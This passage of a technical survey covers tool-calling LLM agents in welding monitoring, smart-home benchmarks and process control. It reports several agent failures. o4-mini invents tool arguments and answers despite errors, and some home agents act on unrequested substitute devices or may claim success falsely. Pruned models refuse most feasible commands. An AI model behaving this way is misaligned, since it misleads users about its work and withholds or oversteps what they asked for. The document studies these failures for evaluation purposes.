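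- **Wrong combination (4 failures).** The agent had the decisive value but named a different cycle.
- **Invented arguments (1 failure).** The agent made up inputs for a tool that takes none, then answered despite the resulting errors.

One trace concerns the first cycle whose tool is not new. The first three cycles on the list have new tools and the fourth, 12891, doesn't. Claude Sonnet 4.6 loaded and classified the cycles one by one and stopped at the fourth. The run by gpt-4.1 went as follows:

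1. It loaded all eight cycles in a row, from 12798 to 12970. Each load replaced the one before.
2. It called `classify` once and got the condition of 12970, the only cycle still in memory.
3. It answered 12798, the first cycle on the list.

Every call the agent made was valid, and its one reading was correct for the cycle it came from. The agent used only 9 of its 60 calls and 3 of its 40 turns, so it hadn't run out of budget. It gave the same wrong answer, 12798, in all three attempts, so taking a majority vote across them would not have caught the error.

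Nine of the 15 failures followed this pattern, in which the agent made eight loads in a row and then answered with the first listed cycle. The tie rule may have contributed to some of them. An agent that reads the same loaded cycle eight times gets eight identical values, and the rule then selects the first cycle on the list. A technician would have little reason to doubt the answer, since 12798 is a real cycle from the batch.

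The same habit can produce correct answers. The answer to the surface question is the first cycle, 12798, so an agent that names it without reading the others gets full marks. All eight cycles have a tool confidence of at least 0.99, so an agent that reads only one of them still gets the right count of zero. The perfect score on the counting question is therefore weak evidence that the agents read every cycle.

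On the displacement question, o4-mini invented arguments for `per_sensor_summary`, which takes none. It supplied made-up sensor values in seven of its eight calls, and the harness rejected all seven with an explicit error. This left the model with a real summary for only one cycle, but it still named a winner. It made 87 calls with invented arguments across the reworded versions of this question, although its score of 17 out of 18 on the main test gives little sign of the problem.

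OpenAI's developer guide *Function calling* describes a strict mode that makes a model's arguments follow the schema, which should stop the model from inventing arguments for a tool that takes none. Strict mode would not stop the agent from skipping a cycle. If a question needs all eight cycles, the harness could check the trace and reject a final answer until the agent has loaded and read every one.

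### One call per turn

Parallel tool calling lets a model request several tool calls in one reply, which saves turns when the calls are independent. Developers can limit OpenAI's models to at most one call per reply by turning off the `parallel_tool_calls` setting.

In October 2026, Ajenifujah and colleagues ran gpt-4.1 on the six questions ten times with parallel calls allowed and ten times with them disabled, using the same tools. It answered 25 of 60 correctly with parallel calls and 60 of 60 without them. The difference is far too large to be chance, and it means gpt-4.1 could compare eight readings.

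When a reply contains eight loads, the model issues them all before it receives any result. By the time it requests a reading, seven of the cycles are no longer in memory. With one call per reply, the model receives confirmation that cycle 12798 is loaded, and the obvious next step is to read it. The model could still load eight cycles over eight turns, so this setting makes the mistake less likely but doesn't rule it out. The team reported this experiment only for gpt-4.1, and it's unclear how much gpt-4.1-mini would gain.

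Anthropic's *Parallel tool use* explains that dependent calls don't belong in one reply because the harness can run them in any order or all at once. According to the guide, Claude puts dependent calls in separate turns, which may partly explain why the Claude models did so well here. If Claude does occasionally group them, Anthropic advises running them all and returning the error from any that fails, so that the model can try again.

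This advice relies on a premature call failing, as it does when a program tries to open a file before creating it. But a welding agent that calls `classify` too early gets a valid reading of whichever cycle is in memory. Even a reply that alternated correctly between loading and reading could mix up the cycles if the harness ran its calls at the same time.

### Naming the cycle in every call

A stateless tool might prevent the error more reliably. If the agent has to name the cycle in each call, as in `classify(cycle=12810)`, the order of the calls doesn't matter, so a later load can't change which cycle is classified. The trace also shows which cycle each value belongs to. Ajenifujah and colleagues are testing this design but have not yet published results.

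OpenAI's guide recommends combining functions that a model always calls in sequence, which would turn `load_cycle` and `classify` into one tool. A smaller fix would keep the existing tools and return the cycle number with every reading. In the failed trace, the output would then have shown that gpt-4.1's one classification belonged to cycle 12970.

MCP has moved in the same direction. Earlier versions let a server keep hidden state for the duration of a session. *Sessionless MCP via Explicit State Handles* (Alexander, 2026), the proposal to remove sessions, points out that nobody had defined how long a session lasts. ChatGPT started a new session for every tool call, while most desktop applications kept one until the user closed the program. A welding server that stored the loaded cycle in a session would lose it between ChatGPT calls. In a desktop application, two conversations could overwrite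 each other's cycle.

A session also holds only one object of each kind, such as one shopping basket or one browser. Under the new design, a tool creates the object and returns an identifier, which the model includes in later calls. Model Context Protocol (2026) describes the advantage as making the state "visible to the model rather than hidden away".

The proposal also considers the objection that a model may miscopy an identifier or lose it when software shortens a long conversation. Alexander replies that current models carry file paths and similar identifiers reliably, and that a shortened conversation would cause trouble with hidden state too. Miscopying a made-up identifier like `bsk_a1b2c3` would normally produce an error message. Miscopying a cycle number is riskier because the wrong number may belong to another real weld, as with 12915 and 12923. A stateless tool also can't force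 the agent to read every cycle, so it would address only some of the coverage failures.

### Instruments that can do only one thing at a time

Du and colleagues, who built the EAA agent for X-ray microscopy, argue for running instrument calls one at a time because a microscope has only one stage position and one focus. Software, by contrast, can hold eight recorded welds at once. Some agent frameworks run the calls in a reply concurrently, but many instrument control libraries can't handle overlapping requests because they keep internal state or expect commands in strict sequence. Two simultaneous movements can also conflict physically.

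Running each tool in its own process, such as an MCP server, protects its internal state from other programs. But the process has to keep running between calls, because a tool that restarts for each call loses its state. EAA's imaging tool needs to keep the last picture so that software can compare it with the next one and calculate how far the view has shifted. The EAA team therefore also lets tools run inside the agent program, where they keep their state, and avoids unnecessary parallel execution there.

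In one demonstration, the agent focused the microscope by moving a lens. It scanned a line across a thin feature to measure sharpness, moved the lens, and took a new picture because each movement also shifted the view. Software automatically measured the shift after every new picture. If the agent departed from the expected order of steps, the harness sent a warning but let it continue. This happened when the agent sensibly repeated the first scan because it contained no recognizable peak. The agent tried eight lens positions, starting from a guess of −200 mm, and found the best focus at −193.5 mm.

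Du and colleagues also tested whether models can follow an instruction to make only one call at a time. Each of four models had to take four pictures with a simulated tool, and all of them made every expected call over ten trials. The published measure doesn't show whether the calls came in separate replies, so an API setting is a safer way to enforce the limit than an instruction in the prompt. The 2026 survey *The Evolution of Tool Use in LLM Agents* likewise identifies keeping state intact as the central difficulty of parallel tool calls.

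### Why long conversations become expensive

Making one call per turn has a price, because the harness resends the whole conversation each time. Suppose the instructions and tool descriptions take $c$ tokens and each turn adds $a$ tokens. The model then receives $c$ tokens on turn 1, $c + a$ on turn 2, and $c + (k-1)a$ on turn $k$. Over $n$ turns, the total input is

$$\sum_{k=1}^{n}\bigl(c+(k-1)a\bigr) = nc + \frac{n(n-1)}{2}\,a$$

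The second term grows roughly with the square of the number of turns. It dominates in a long conversation, so doubling the turns nearly quadruples the tokens used.

The next table applies this to the welding monitor, with an assumed 1,500 tokens for the instructions and 200 for each call and its result. Each run ends with one more turn for the answer.

| Interface | Turns for 8 cycles | Input tokens for 8 cycles | Input tokens for 100 cycles |
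|---|---|---|---|
| Load and read separately, one call per turn | 17 | 52,700 | 4,321,500 |
| Name the cycle, one call per turn | 9 | 20,700 | 1,161,500 |
| Name the cycle, all calls in one turn | 2 | 4,600 | 23,000 |

A stateless tool saves tokens mainly because it makes parallel calls safe.

In the measured runs, Haiku received about 48 times as many tokens as it produced. The fastest model, gpt-4.1, used the fewest input tokens, probably because it made calls in parallel, which also led to many of its wrong answers. Disabling parallel calls should make gpt-4.1 slower and more expensive, though the team gives no figures for that.

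With prefix caching, model providers reuse the processing of text that the model has already received and charge less for it. *The Harness Effect* (2026) puts the price of cached tokens at about a tenth of the normal rate. The costs in the welding study match full list prices, so a plant that used caching could pay considerably less. But as *TurnCost* (2026) points out, a token added on one turn still costs something on every later turn. In the most expensive case in the table, about 99% of the 4.3 million tokens would come from the cache, and the bill would still equal the price of about 470,000 uncached tokens.

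*Agentic Context Management* (2026) proposes a fixed limit on the conversation's length, so the total number of tokens processed grows in proportion to the number of turns. With 500 new tokens per turn and a limit of 4,000, this cuts the total over 100 turns by a factor of about 6. For a batch question, however, the harness would have to save the readings elsewhere before shortening the conversation, or the agent might compare only the latest few cycles.

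### Larger batches, newer models and a short script

Eight cycles is a small batch for a factory, and models can leave out calls when they group many in one reply. In the tool-calling tests by Patel and colleagues, Claude Sonnet 5 made every required call for up to 70 items, but did so in only 75% of cases at 72 items and in none at 100. GPT-5 began to leave out calls above 13 items, while GPT-5.6 Sol made all 100. Sonnet 5 also covered all 100 when it wrote a script with a loop. The same tests included questions such as which three countries have the largest populations. Models often answered these correctly from memory without making the calls, which a grader that checked only the final answer would have missed.

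The welding results come from one process, one set of classifiers and one interface, with three attempts per question in the main test. The models also differ in age. GPT-4.1 dates from April 2025, and the study includes none of OpenAI's later GPT-5 or GPT-6 models, so the gap in the table between the two companies' models is weak evidence about their current ones. Extended thinking, in which a model reasons at length before it replies, made no difference for Opus and Sonnet, but the team tried it only on questions that both models already answered correctly.

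As Ajenifujah and colleagues acknowledge, a short script such as the grading program answers all six questions exactly. It makes no orchestration errors and uses no tokens. The agent is useful only because a technician can ask it for something that nobody has written a script for.

A plant could keep that advantage and let ordinary software collect the readings. The model would translate "which tool should we change first?" into a list of cycles, a quantity and a rule, and a tested program would read every cycle and apply the rule. The model could still choose the wrong quantity, but the technician would check three short items instead of a trace of twenty calls.

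## Smart homes with missing devices and delayed effects

Every question in the welding study had an answer in the data, but people at home may ask an agent to turn on an air conditioner in a room that doesn't have one. No endpoint exists for this request, so the agent should change nothing and explain why. Other requests are possible but take effect later, because a room needs time to cool or because the user wants the lights on when the dishwasher finishes. In both cases, an agent can make a valid call, receive a normal reply and still leave the home in the wrong state.

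### Requests for devices that don't exist

*HomeBench* (Li, Guo and colleagues, 2025) tested 13 language models on 100 simulated homes, each with at least 47 devices. The devices are small Python programs with functions such as `set_brightness`. The prompt lists every device's state and every function the model may call. The model replies with function calls, and with `error_input` for anything the home can't do.

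Each instruction concerns one or more devices and may be valid, invalid or a mixture of both. The table shows how often three of the models, given four worked examples in the prompt, got an entire instruction right.

| Instruction | Test cases | Qwen2.5-7B | GPT-4o | o3-mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One device, valid | 6,187 | 67.0% | 74.3% | 83.8% |
| One device, invalid | 6,765 | 14.1% | 87.1% | 88.4% |
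| Several devices, all valid | 245 | 37.6% | 45.7% | 57.5% |
| Several devices, all invalid | 97 | 0.0% | 61.9% | 64.0% |
| Several devices, mixed | 4,072 | 0.5% | 23.4% | 38.5% |

The length of mixed instructions may explain most of their difficulty. They contain 6.2 operations on average, and one mistake fails the whole instruction. If o3-mini got each operation right 86% of the time, independently, it would complete about $0.86^{6.2}$, or 39%, of the instructions. This is almost exactly its score, and 86% is in line with its results on single devices.

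GPT-4o scored 0% when an instruction involved several devices and all were invalid, a result highlighted in the paper's abstract. The prompts contained no examples, and the score may be largely due to the output format. The model had to return one `error_input` for each impossible part of the instruction, so a single error for the whole instruction counted as a failure. With examples, the score rose to 61.9%.

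Li and colleagues sorted GPT-4o's errors into three categories. In "unfaithfulness" errors, the model rejects a valid command, for example by treating a light that is off as broken. In "attention" errors, it overlooks information in the prompt, such as the absence of a device. In "key" errors, its output deviates from the required format, for example by putting quotation marks around the name of a mode. GPT-4o rejected 805 of the 6,187 valid single-device commands and made attention errors on 873 of the 6,765 invalid ones, about 13% in each case. It failed on another 668 valid commands because of formatting errors in its output, which ordinary software could often repair.

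On an RTX 3090, a consumer graphics card, Qwen2.5-7B took 2.0 seconds per instruction, Llama3-8B 2.5, Mistral-7B 3.1 and Gemma2-9B 6.9. These delays are tolerable for a light switch. Qwen's failures on invalid commands are a bigger obstacle. Qwen improved a lot after training on the benchmark's own examples and beat GPT-4o in every category, but it still scored below 70% on mixed instructions and on valid instructions for several devices.

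### Acting on a similar device or refusing everything

A shortened version of one of HomeBench's mixed instructions tells the assistant to set the guest bedroom's air conditioner to 16 °C, turn off the study lights and set the master bedroom's dehumidifier to 60. The master bedroom has no dehumidifier, so the correct output is:

```
guest_bedroom.air_conditioner.set_temperature(16)
study_room.light.turn_off()
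error_input
```

Suppose the study does have a dehumidifier. One agent carries out the first two commands and sets the study's dehumidifier to 60. Another returns three errors without carrying out any command. HomeBench's success rate counts both as failures. Its second measure, F1, combines the share of the agent's outputs that are correct with the share of the required outputs that it produced. The first agent gets an F1 of 0.67 and the second gets 0.33.

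The user might prefer the second agent. The first leaves the bedroom damp, dries out the study and may report that everything is done. The second leaves the lights on, but the user knows this at once and can turn them off by hand. Neither mistake matters much with a dehumidifier, but turning on the wrong oven or unlocking the wrong door could be dangerous. Refusing can also cause harm, for example if someone asks the agent to lock the front door and falls asleep before it replies. A reasonable rule would be to carry out the valid parts of the request, report the missing device and ask before using a device that the user didn't mention.

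In *Trail*, Masood, Vasisht and Gupta (2026) asked three small versions of Qwen2.5 to turn on the bedroom air conditioner in a home described as having none. The version with 7 billion parameters produced `bedroom.AC.on()`, which is harmless because no such function exists and the call would fail. The two smaller versions set the living-room thermostat, one to 24 °C and the other to 26 °C. These calls are valid, so they would pass a schema check, and they could heat the living room when the user wanted to cool the bedroom. *Proactive Rejection and Grounded Execution* (2026) calls such substitution "forced hallucination" and attributes it to the lack of a mechanism for rejecting requests.

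### Small models that run in the home

A model that runs locally keeps the household's data private and works without an internet connection, but it has to fit on modest hardware. Developers can shrink a model by removing some of its layers or other components, which is called pruning. In *What Breaks Under Pruning in Smart Homes, and When?*, Zhang, Lange and colleagues (2026) pruned four Qwen models at Amazon and retrained them on home control. They then compared the models' outputs with stored answers from three datasets, without using live devices.

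Pruning 10% of a conventional model usually reduced accuracy by less than 0.6 percentage points. Pruning 50% reduced accuracy by 24.2 points on choosing the device, 21.1 on the operation, and 20.7 on the value, but only 14.5 on the name of the setting. A heavily pruned model may therefore still recognize a request to change the brightness but pick the wrong lamp or level.

Pruning also made some models refuse far too often. The original Qwen3-4B refused 7.7% of the HomeBench commands it could have carried out, but it refused 80.8% after one method removed half of the model. The same pruned model correctly refused to act on 99.9% of impossible requests, so it would have scored almost perfectly on a test with only those requests. Pruning hurt performance most on partly possible requests, because the model has to act on one part and refuse another.

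A mixture-of-experts model, which uses only a few of its many components for each token, tolerated pruning much better. Zhang and colleagues removed 70% of these components, cutting the model from 35 billion to about 12.5 billion parameters, and overall accuracy hardly changed. Results on individual instructions were less stable. On HomeBench, 14.1% of instructions switched between success and failure at least once across the series of pruned versions, as did 33.7% of the instructions that were only partly possible to carry out.

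Trail takes a different approach and lets the model choose only from devices that exist. Like the accelerator agents that search a tree of channels, it first picks a room, then a device and then an operation. It uses a decision model, which scores a list of options instead of writing text. Every list includes "none", and Trail multiplies the probabilities of the best real options:

$$c = p(\text{room}) \times p(\text{device}) \times p(\text{operation})$$

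Trail refuses a request if $c$ falls below a threshold. Suppose the user asks to turn on the bedroom air conditioner, but the bedroom contains only a lamp. The model might assign a probability of 0.98 to the bedroom, 0.90 to "turn on", and 0.10 to the lamp, with most of the remaining device probability on "none". The product of the three is about 0.09, so Trail would not turn on the lamp.

In a simulated test that changed the homes and their descriptions, Trail was right 85.3% of the time, compared with 69.8% for a model of similar size that Masood and colleagues trained to write commands directly. Trail did slightly worse than the best alternative on ordinary requests. Its confidence score doesn't cover the value, which Trail selects afterwards. When asked to make a room at 21 °C "a bit warmer", it chose 26 °C instead of the expected 22 °C.

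More reasoning steps may not help a small model. *AdaHome* (2026) compared several assistant designs on small models in a test home with 12 predefined devices and found that complex reasoning pipelines suited these models poorly.

### Rooms that take time to change

In HomeBench, a command takes effect immediately and changes nothing else in the home. *SimuHome* (Seo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) simulates devices that gradually change a room's temperature, humidity and air quality. Its 17 device types follow Matter, an industry standard for how smart home devices communicate. Some commands also depend on others, so an agent may have to turn on an air conditioner before setting its fan speed.

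The simulator updates each room every tenth of a second. It adds the effects of all active devices to the current value $x$, then moves the result slightly toward the room's normal value $b$:

$$\tilde{x} = x + \sum_i \Delta x_i \qquad\qquad x_{\text{next}} = \tilde{x} + \alpha\,\Delta t\,(b - \tilde{x})$$

The constant $\alpha$ determines how quickly the room recovers after the devices stop. With the default values, half of a temperature change disappears in about 58 minutes, half of a humidity change in 69 seconds, and half of a dust change in 7 seconds. Humidity and dust changes usually disappear more slowly in real rooms. Seo and colleagues describe the equations as a simplified model for testing agents, not an accurate physical simulation.

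Eighteen agents, all ReAct loops, were tested on 600 episodes. The episodes cover six types of request, with 50 possible and 50 impossible versions of each. A request can be impossible because the device is missing, because it is already running at full power, or because the times in the request contradict each other. For possible requests that change something, software checks the final state of the home and whether the agent looked up the room's devices first, so a lucky guess doesn't count. A language model judges how the agent handles impossible requests.

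| Request | GPT-4.1, possible | GPT-4.1, impossible | GPT-5.1, possible | GPT-5.1, impossible | GPT-5.1, seconds (possible) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Report a reading or setting | 98% | 82% | 100% | 94% | 36 |
| Respond to a vague complaint | 44% | 44% | 80% | 50% | 109 |
| Set a named device | 84% | 88% | 86% | 92% | 79 |
| Act at a set time | 50% | 12% | 60% | 100% | 121 |
| Act when a device finishes | 46% | 34% | 72% | 92% | 135 |
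| Coordinate several devices | 34% | 32% | 56% | 44% | 113 |

Each score comes from 50 episodes, so a ten-point gap can easily be chance. But GPT-5.1, which reasons at length before acting, was clearly better at detecting contradictory times. It took more than 100 seconds on most of the harder requests. GPT-4.1 took at most 30 seconds, which is already slow for someone waiting for a light to turn on. Models with fewer than 7 billion parameters failed almost everything except simple questions and some direct commands.

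GPT-4.1's score of 44% on possible complaints is partly due to the timing of the test. When a user wanted more or less light, the model often faded the lamp over two or three seconds, but the software checked the brightness immediately. Delaying the check by three seconds raised the score to 62%.

In 23 of GPT-4.1's 28 failures on impossible complaints, the model detected the problem but responded badly. For instance, after finding no heat pump in the kitchen, it ran the one in the living room. It had looked up the right information, so a better list of devices would not have prevented this.

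### Why scheduling is hardest

One SimuHome user wants the living-room air purifier to start at 40% fan speed 20 minutes after the washing machine finishes. The washer has 59 minutes left. The agent has to read the remaining time, add 20 minutes, convert the 79-minute delay to a clock time and schedule a list of commands for then. The scheduling tool then confirms that it has stored the list.

Suppose the agent schedules a fan speed change for 79 minutes later but forgets to turn the purifier on first. The command fails after the agent has finished, and the simulator sends no error. Seo and colleagues chose this behavior because real platforms can't fully check a command in advance, as someone may change or unplug the device in the meantime. If the agent had sent the command directly, it would have received an error and could have tried again. Across the four models whose tool errors the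 team analyzed, more than 40% of the successes with named devices included a recovery from an invalid call.

GPT-4.1 failed 85 of the 150 feasible scheduling episodes. The most common cause, in 34 cases, was a wrong device or command or a missing step. Miscalculated times caused 21 failures and poor plans caused 16. Many of these mistakes would have been easy to fix if the model had received an error message.

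The team gave the agent another chance in two ways. In the first, the simulator prompted it every five minutes to review its schedule, and again after the commands had run, without indicating whether they had worked. The agent repaired 7 of the 85 failures. In the second, a simulated user told it that the device was not in the expected state, and it repaired 52. GPT-4.1 could usually fix a bad schedule once told of the problem, but it rarely found the fault by itself.

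Seo and colleagues consider the second method unrealistic because it requires knowing the correct result in advance. But ordinary software could do part of this job. At the scheduled time, a harness could compare each device's readback with the stored command and report any difference to the agent. This would reveal a purifier that never started, but not one the agent had scheduled for the wrong hour.

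The team also suggests running a plan in the simulator at high speed before sending it to the real home. The test run could catch a missing step or a conflict between two schedules, if the simulated devices behave like the real ones.

Training on correct examples barely improved scheduling. After training on 204 successful runs by GPT-5.1, two smaller models improved by up to 26 points at declining impossible requests, but neither improved at coordinating several devices.

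### The whole home in the prompt or one query at a time

HomeBench puts a description of the whole home in the prompt, which takes more than 3,000 tokens, while SimuHome has the agent query each room and device. *SMH-Bench* (2026) compares success rates for the two methods on 1,100 tasks in simulated homes with up to 135 devices. In one setting, the model gets a summary of the entire home and has to answer in one reply. In the other, it starts with basic lists of rooms and devices and queries their states and functions as needed.

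| Model | All tasks | Vague requests | Automation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 83.5 / 85.2% | 72.7 / 92.0% | 70.7 / 64.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 76.7 / 84.1% | 61.3 / 91.3% | 68.7 / 68.7% |
| GPT-5.4 | 80.9 / 79.6% | 78.0 / 84.7% | 65.3 / 49.3% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 49.2 / 64.3% | 47.3 / 69.3% | 25.3 / 36.0% |

Queries helped most with vague requests, where the agent can check the current state before it acts or asks the user. For automation rules, which run at a certain time or when a sensor changes, GPT-5.4 did much better with the summary. Automation was the weakest category for most of the models, so the problem Seo and colleagues found persists in newer ones. The querying agent also had several turns, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of how the model gets its information.

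Neither method prevented scores from falling as homes became more complex. With the summary, Gemini 3.1 Pro's score fell from 95.3% in the simplest homes to 83.8% in the most complex, and Qwen3.5-9B's fell from 73.3% to 46.7%. The querying agents' scores declined in a similar way.

A ReAct loop may not help if the prompt already contains everything the model needs. In *Increasing Resilience of Smart Home Agents*, Terrazas and Cotilla-Sanchez (2026) ran six models on 250 of HomeBench's mixed instructions, with the relevant devices and functions in the prompt. Adding the loop slightly lowered the F1 scores of four models, raised that of Grok 4.1 from 86.3% to 88.0%, and lowered that of the small Gemma-2-27B from 34.3% to 27.7%.

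In HomeBench, Li and colleagues tried to include only the relevant rooms in a Qwen model's prompt, selecting them by similarity of meaning, but this failed. For about 74% of single-device instructions, the selected text contained none of the device states the model needed. The model's score on valid instructions fell and its score on invalid ones rose, because a model that sees no suitable device will reject a request whether or not it is possible. A higher score on invalid instructions can therefore result from poor room selection rather than better judgment.

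Queries also take longer. GPT-4o took 1.2 seconds to give a single reply in HomeBench, while GPT-4.1 took 23 seconds to set named devices in SimuHome. The tasks and models differ, but most of the gap probably comes from the extra turns in SimuHome.

The advantage of a query is that its answer is recent. Suppose a home has 50 devices and each changes about once an hour for reasons unrelated to the agent. During a 109-second run like GPT-5.1's, the chance that at least one of them changes is

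$$1 - e^{-50 \times 109/3600} \approx 0.78$$

The chance is only 3% for any particular device. An agent can reduce this risk further by reading the device's state again just before it sends the command. The list of devices changes much less often than their states, so it makes sense to keep the list in the prompt and query the states.

In *HearthNet*, Zhan, Li and colleagues (2026) used real lights, speakers, a camera and a television to test a safeguard against commands based on outdated information. Four agents share a record of the home, and each change to the record creates a new numbered version. Each command includes the version number its sender used, and the system rejects the command if the relevant state has changed since that version. In one test, the team restarted an agent, which then tried to repeat a command from before the restart. The system rejected all five such commands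 and made no false rejections. The check took less than 0.01 milliseconds, while a complete request took a median of 8 seconds because several models had to respond in turn.

The results are encouraging, but they come from one home with about ten devices and very few trials. The check also compares a command with the shared record rather than the device's actual state. If someone turns off a lamp at the wall and the lamp doesn't report it, the record stays the same and an outdated command passes the check.

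### Faults that simulated homes leave out

HomeBench counts a command as successful if the text of the call is correct. SimuHome also checks the resulting state, but its sensors always report the simulated temperature correctly, and a valid command to a device that is ready for it always works. It also leaves out connecting devices to a network. A real lamp can lose its connection, run out of battery or report that it is on when the bulb has failed. An agent's score in these simulators doesn't show how it would handle such faults.

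In *SmartBench*, Zou, Yan and colleagues (2026) tested whether language models can recognize faults from smart-home data. They combined recordings from real homes with sequences generated by GPT-5, then edited half of the 4,400 samples to add a problem, such as a lost network connection or a humidifier that runs while the humidity falls. The models read the data but did not control any devices.

Models did best on problems visible in a single snapshot of the home. GPT-5 found 68.9% of these problems and raised false alarms on 5.5% of normal snapshots. At that rate, hourly checks would produce about 1.3 false alarms a day. On problems that appear only over time, Gemini 2.5 Pro had the highest F1, 67.6%, just above the 66.7% that a program would get by always raising the alarm, since half of the samples contain a problem. Gemini came close to doing that, with false alarms on 78.2% of normal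 sequences. The models also had trouble naming the device at fault.

Terrazas and Cotilla-Sanchez tested how agents respond after a failure. With help from Claude Opus 4.7, they wrote 50 cases, including power cuts, disagreeing sensors and automations that stopped halfway, and held back 25 for the evaluation. They compared each model's commands with a list of correct ones, and no model got an F1 above 49%. They conclude that agent loops generally help with such cases, but the differences between a loop and a single reply are smaller than the margins of error, which are mostly 8 to 10 points because there are only 25 cases.

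The same team also connected an agent to Home Assistant, a widely used open-source program for controlling a home. The agent could read and change devices and manage automations through the program's REST API, using a temporary access token that the user could revoke. It turned lights on and off and wrote working automations, and it couldn't reach the parts of the system that the team had closed to it. The home contained dummy devices and real ones, such as a smart light, but nothing critical was connected. The paper gives no success rate for this trial.

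A more demanding test would be to unplug a lamp during a run and see whether the agent notices. If the lamp's last reported state is still "on", rereading that state won't reveal the fault, but a light sensor or a power meter on the socket would. A household can add either one cheaply, whereas the physical effect of a command is much harder to observe on some scientific instruments.

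## Factory and process control when the model is slower than the process

GPT-5.1 took nearly two minutes to respond to a complaint about a simulated room. A room's temperature changes little in that time, but many industrial processes change faster. An agent may read every sensor correctly, choose the right adjustment and still make things worse because the process has changed before the command arrives. The printer agent avoided this by pausing for 15 to 45 seconds per layer, but a plant can rarely pause a chemical reaction while a model responds.

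### How much delay a loop tolerates

Suppose the temperature in a tank rises and falls around its target once every 60 seconds. An agent reads the temperature at its peak and correctly turns the heater down. If the command takes 30 seconds to arrive, the tank is at its coldest by then, and the lower setting makes it even colder.

Control engineers calculate the tolerable delay from two properties of the feedback loop. The crossover frequency, $\omega_c$, is roughly the fastest oscillation that the loop still corrects at full strength. The phase margin, $\varphi_m$, is how much further the correction can lag at that frequency before it reinforces the oscillation instead of opposing it. A delay of $\tau$ seconds adds a lag of $\omega_c\tau$ radians, so the loop reaches the edge of stability at

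$$\tau_{\max} = \frac{\varphi_m}{\omega_c}$$

A phase margin of 60 degrees is 1.05 radians, or a sixth of a cycle. At a crossover of 0.1 radians per second, a cycle takes 63 seconds, so the loop tolerates about 10 seconds of extra delay. If the agent adds 30 seconds, the crossover must be below $1.05/30$, or about 0.035 radians per second, where a cycle takes three minutes.

The delay in a real loop needs to stay well below this limit, because the loop oscillates more as the delay approaches it. An agent that decides every 30 seconds also holds each setting for 30 seconds, which adds about 15 seconds to the average delay. With a total delay of 45 seconds, the crossover has to be below 0.023.

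A few slow replies can upset a control loop that copes with the rest, so the average response time is also the wrong figure to use. *Triage Before Fine-Tuning* (2026) instead uses the 95th percentile of the time from the newest sensor data to when the plan reaches the controller. It also points out that software can compensate for a delay if the process drifts at a known, constant rate. If a tank fills by 0.2 percentage points per second and the agent takes 30 seconds, the agent can plan for a level 6 points higher than the one it read. This works less well if the response time varies. If replies take anywhere from 11 to 73 seconds, the level could be 2 to 15 points higher.

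Performance can drop abruptly once the delay passes a certain length. In *Selective ROM Weight Storage for Responsive LLM Control on Edge Robots* (2026), simulated robots completed about 88% of tasks in changing scenes at both the shortest decision delay and five times that delay. They completed 52% at ten times the shortest delay and 28% at twenty times.

### Planning a way out of a fault

Some decisions in a plant can wait a few seconds. After a fault, for example, the equipment may stop in a safe state until someone works out how to restart it. In *Autonomous Control Leveraging LLMs*, Vyas and Mercangöz (2025) tested language models on this kind of planning, then had them control a pair of heaters.

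The planning test used finite state machines, which list the states a system can be in and the permitted transitions between them. In `{0: [1, 2], 1: [2], 2: [0]}`, the system can go from state 0 to state 1 or 2, from 1 to 2, and from 2 to 0. The model had to find a permitted path from a faulty state to normal operation. A validator checked every step. If a step was invalid, the model received a prompt describing the problem and asking for a new path, up to five times.

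The table gives the range of results across ten sizes of state machine, from 4 states to 25.

| Model | First path valid | Valid after reprompts | Average seconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 80–100% | 100% | 2.7–4.3 |
| GPT-4o mini | 70–100% | 100% | 1.7–3.1 |
| Llama 3.2 3B, run locally | 25–95% | 30–95% | 4.0–36.9 |

Some of the paper's figures are not quite consistent. It counts 180 state machines, but 20 for each of ten sizes would be 200. For the smallest machines, it reports that GPT-4o mini's first paths were valid 75% of the time and its final paths 100% of the time, with no reprompts, so at least one of the averages must leave out some cases.

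The two OpenAI models clearly benefited from the validator. Llama often repeated a path it had been told to avoid, so reprompting raised its average success only from 53% to 61%.

The validator was so effective because it had a complete list of permitted transitions and could detect every invalid step. It couldn't check whether a permitted step was wise, and in a real plant, opening a valve may be possible in a state where it is dangerous. Vyas and Mercangöz also generated the state machines at random instead of deriving them from plant data. The shortest path usually had only two or three steps, and a standard search program would find it every time in a fraction of a second. A language model would be more useful for working out the plant's state from alarms and operators' notes, but this test didn't cover that task.

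### Controlling heaters directly

For the second test, Vyas and Mercangöz used two small heaters from a kit for teaching process control. A fan cooled one of them, and the controller had to keep their average temperature at a target. The model proposed a power for each heater for the next 30 seconds. One check was whether this would bring the average closer to the target, and another was whether both values were between 0 and 0.3 watts. If a check failed, the model was prompted again. After a fixed number of rounds, the harness applied the best proposal so far.

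On the real heaters, a decision took 34 seconds on average and up to 73. The team then built a digital twin and paused it while the model worked. This cut the average to 12 seconds, although the slowest decision took 93. They attribute the longer times on the real equipment to the heaters changing temperature during the reprompts, which made new readings conflict with the model's predictions and caused more rejections and delay.

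The next table compares the models with a PID controller. The error is the average distance from the target over time.

| Equipment | Controller | Error (°C) | Reprompts for temperature | Reprompts for power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real heaters | PID | 0.76 | – | – |
| Real heaters | GPT-3.5 | 1.03 | 39 | 20 |
| Digital twin | PID | 0.21 | – | – |
| Digital twin | GPT-3.5 | 0.62 | 19 | 0 |
| Digital twin | GPT-4o | 0.82 | 32 | 0 |
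| Digital twin | GPT-4o mini | 1.29 | 13 | 0 |
| Digital twin | Llama 3.2 | 1.88 | 3 | 9 |
| Digital twin | Llama 3 8B | 2.12 | 2 | 6 |

GPT-3.5's error was 35% larger than the PID controller's on the real heaters and almost three times as large on the digital twin, so the abstract's description of the performance as similar to PID control is generous. The digital twin tests the decisions themselves better, because the pause removed the effect of the delay. The models still did worse than the PID controller there, so speed was not their only problem.

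Vyas and Mercangöz found several mistakes in the models' physics. A model sometimes gave both heaters the same power even though one was already hotter, or ignored the heat they lost to the air. In one example, a model calculated the next 30 seconds in a single step and predicted a temperature 3.3 °C too high, compared with an error of 0.1 °C after 3 seconds. Current models are better at such calculations, but a simulation tool would still be more dependable, and the team's general design includes one.

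A slower process gives the model more time. In *Large Language Models for Control* (Rasheed, Ravik and San, 2025), GPT-4o set the heater and fan of a greenhouse about half a meter wide, with a live plant inside. It followed the target temperature reasonably well even without tools. Access to old data or a predictive model changed how GPT-4o used the heater but didn't reliably make it more accurate. The operator could also change the goal in plain language. Agents prompted to use the fan less did so, although some then cooled the greenhouse too slowly.

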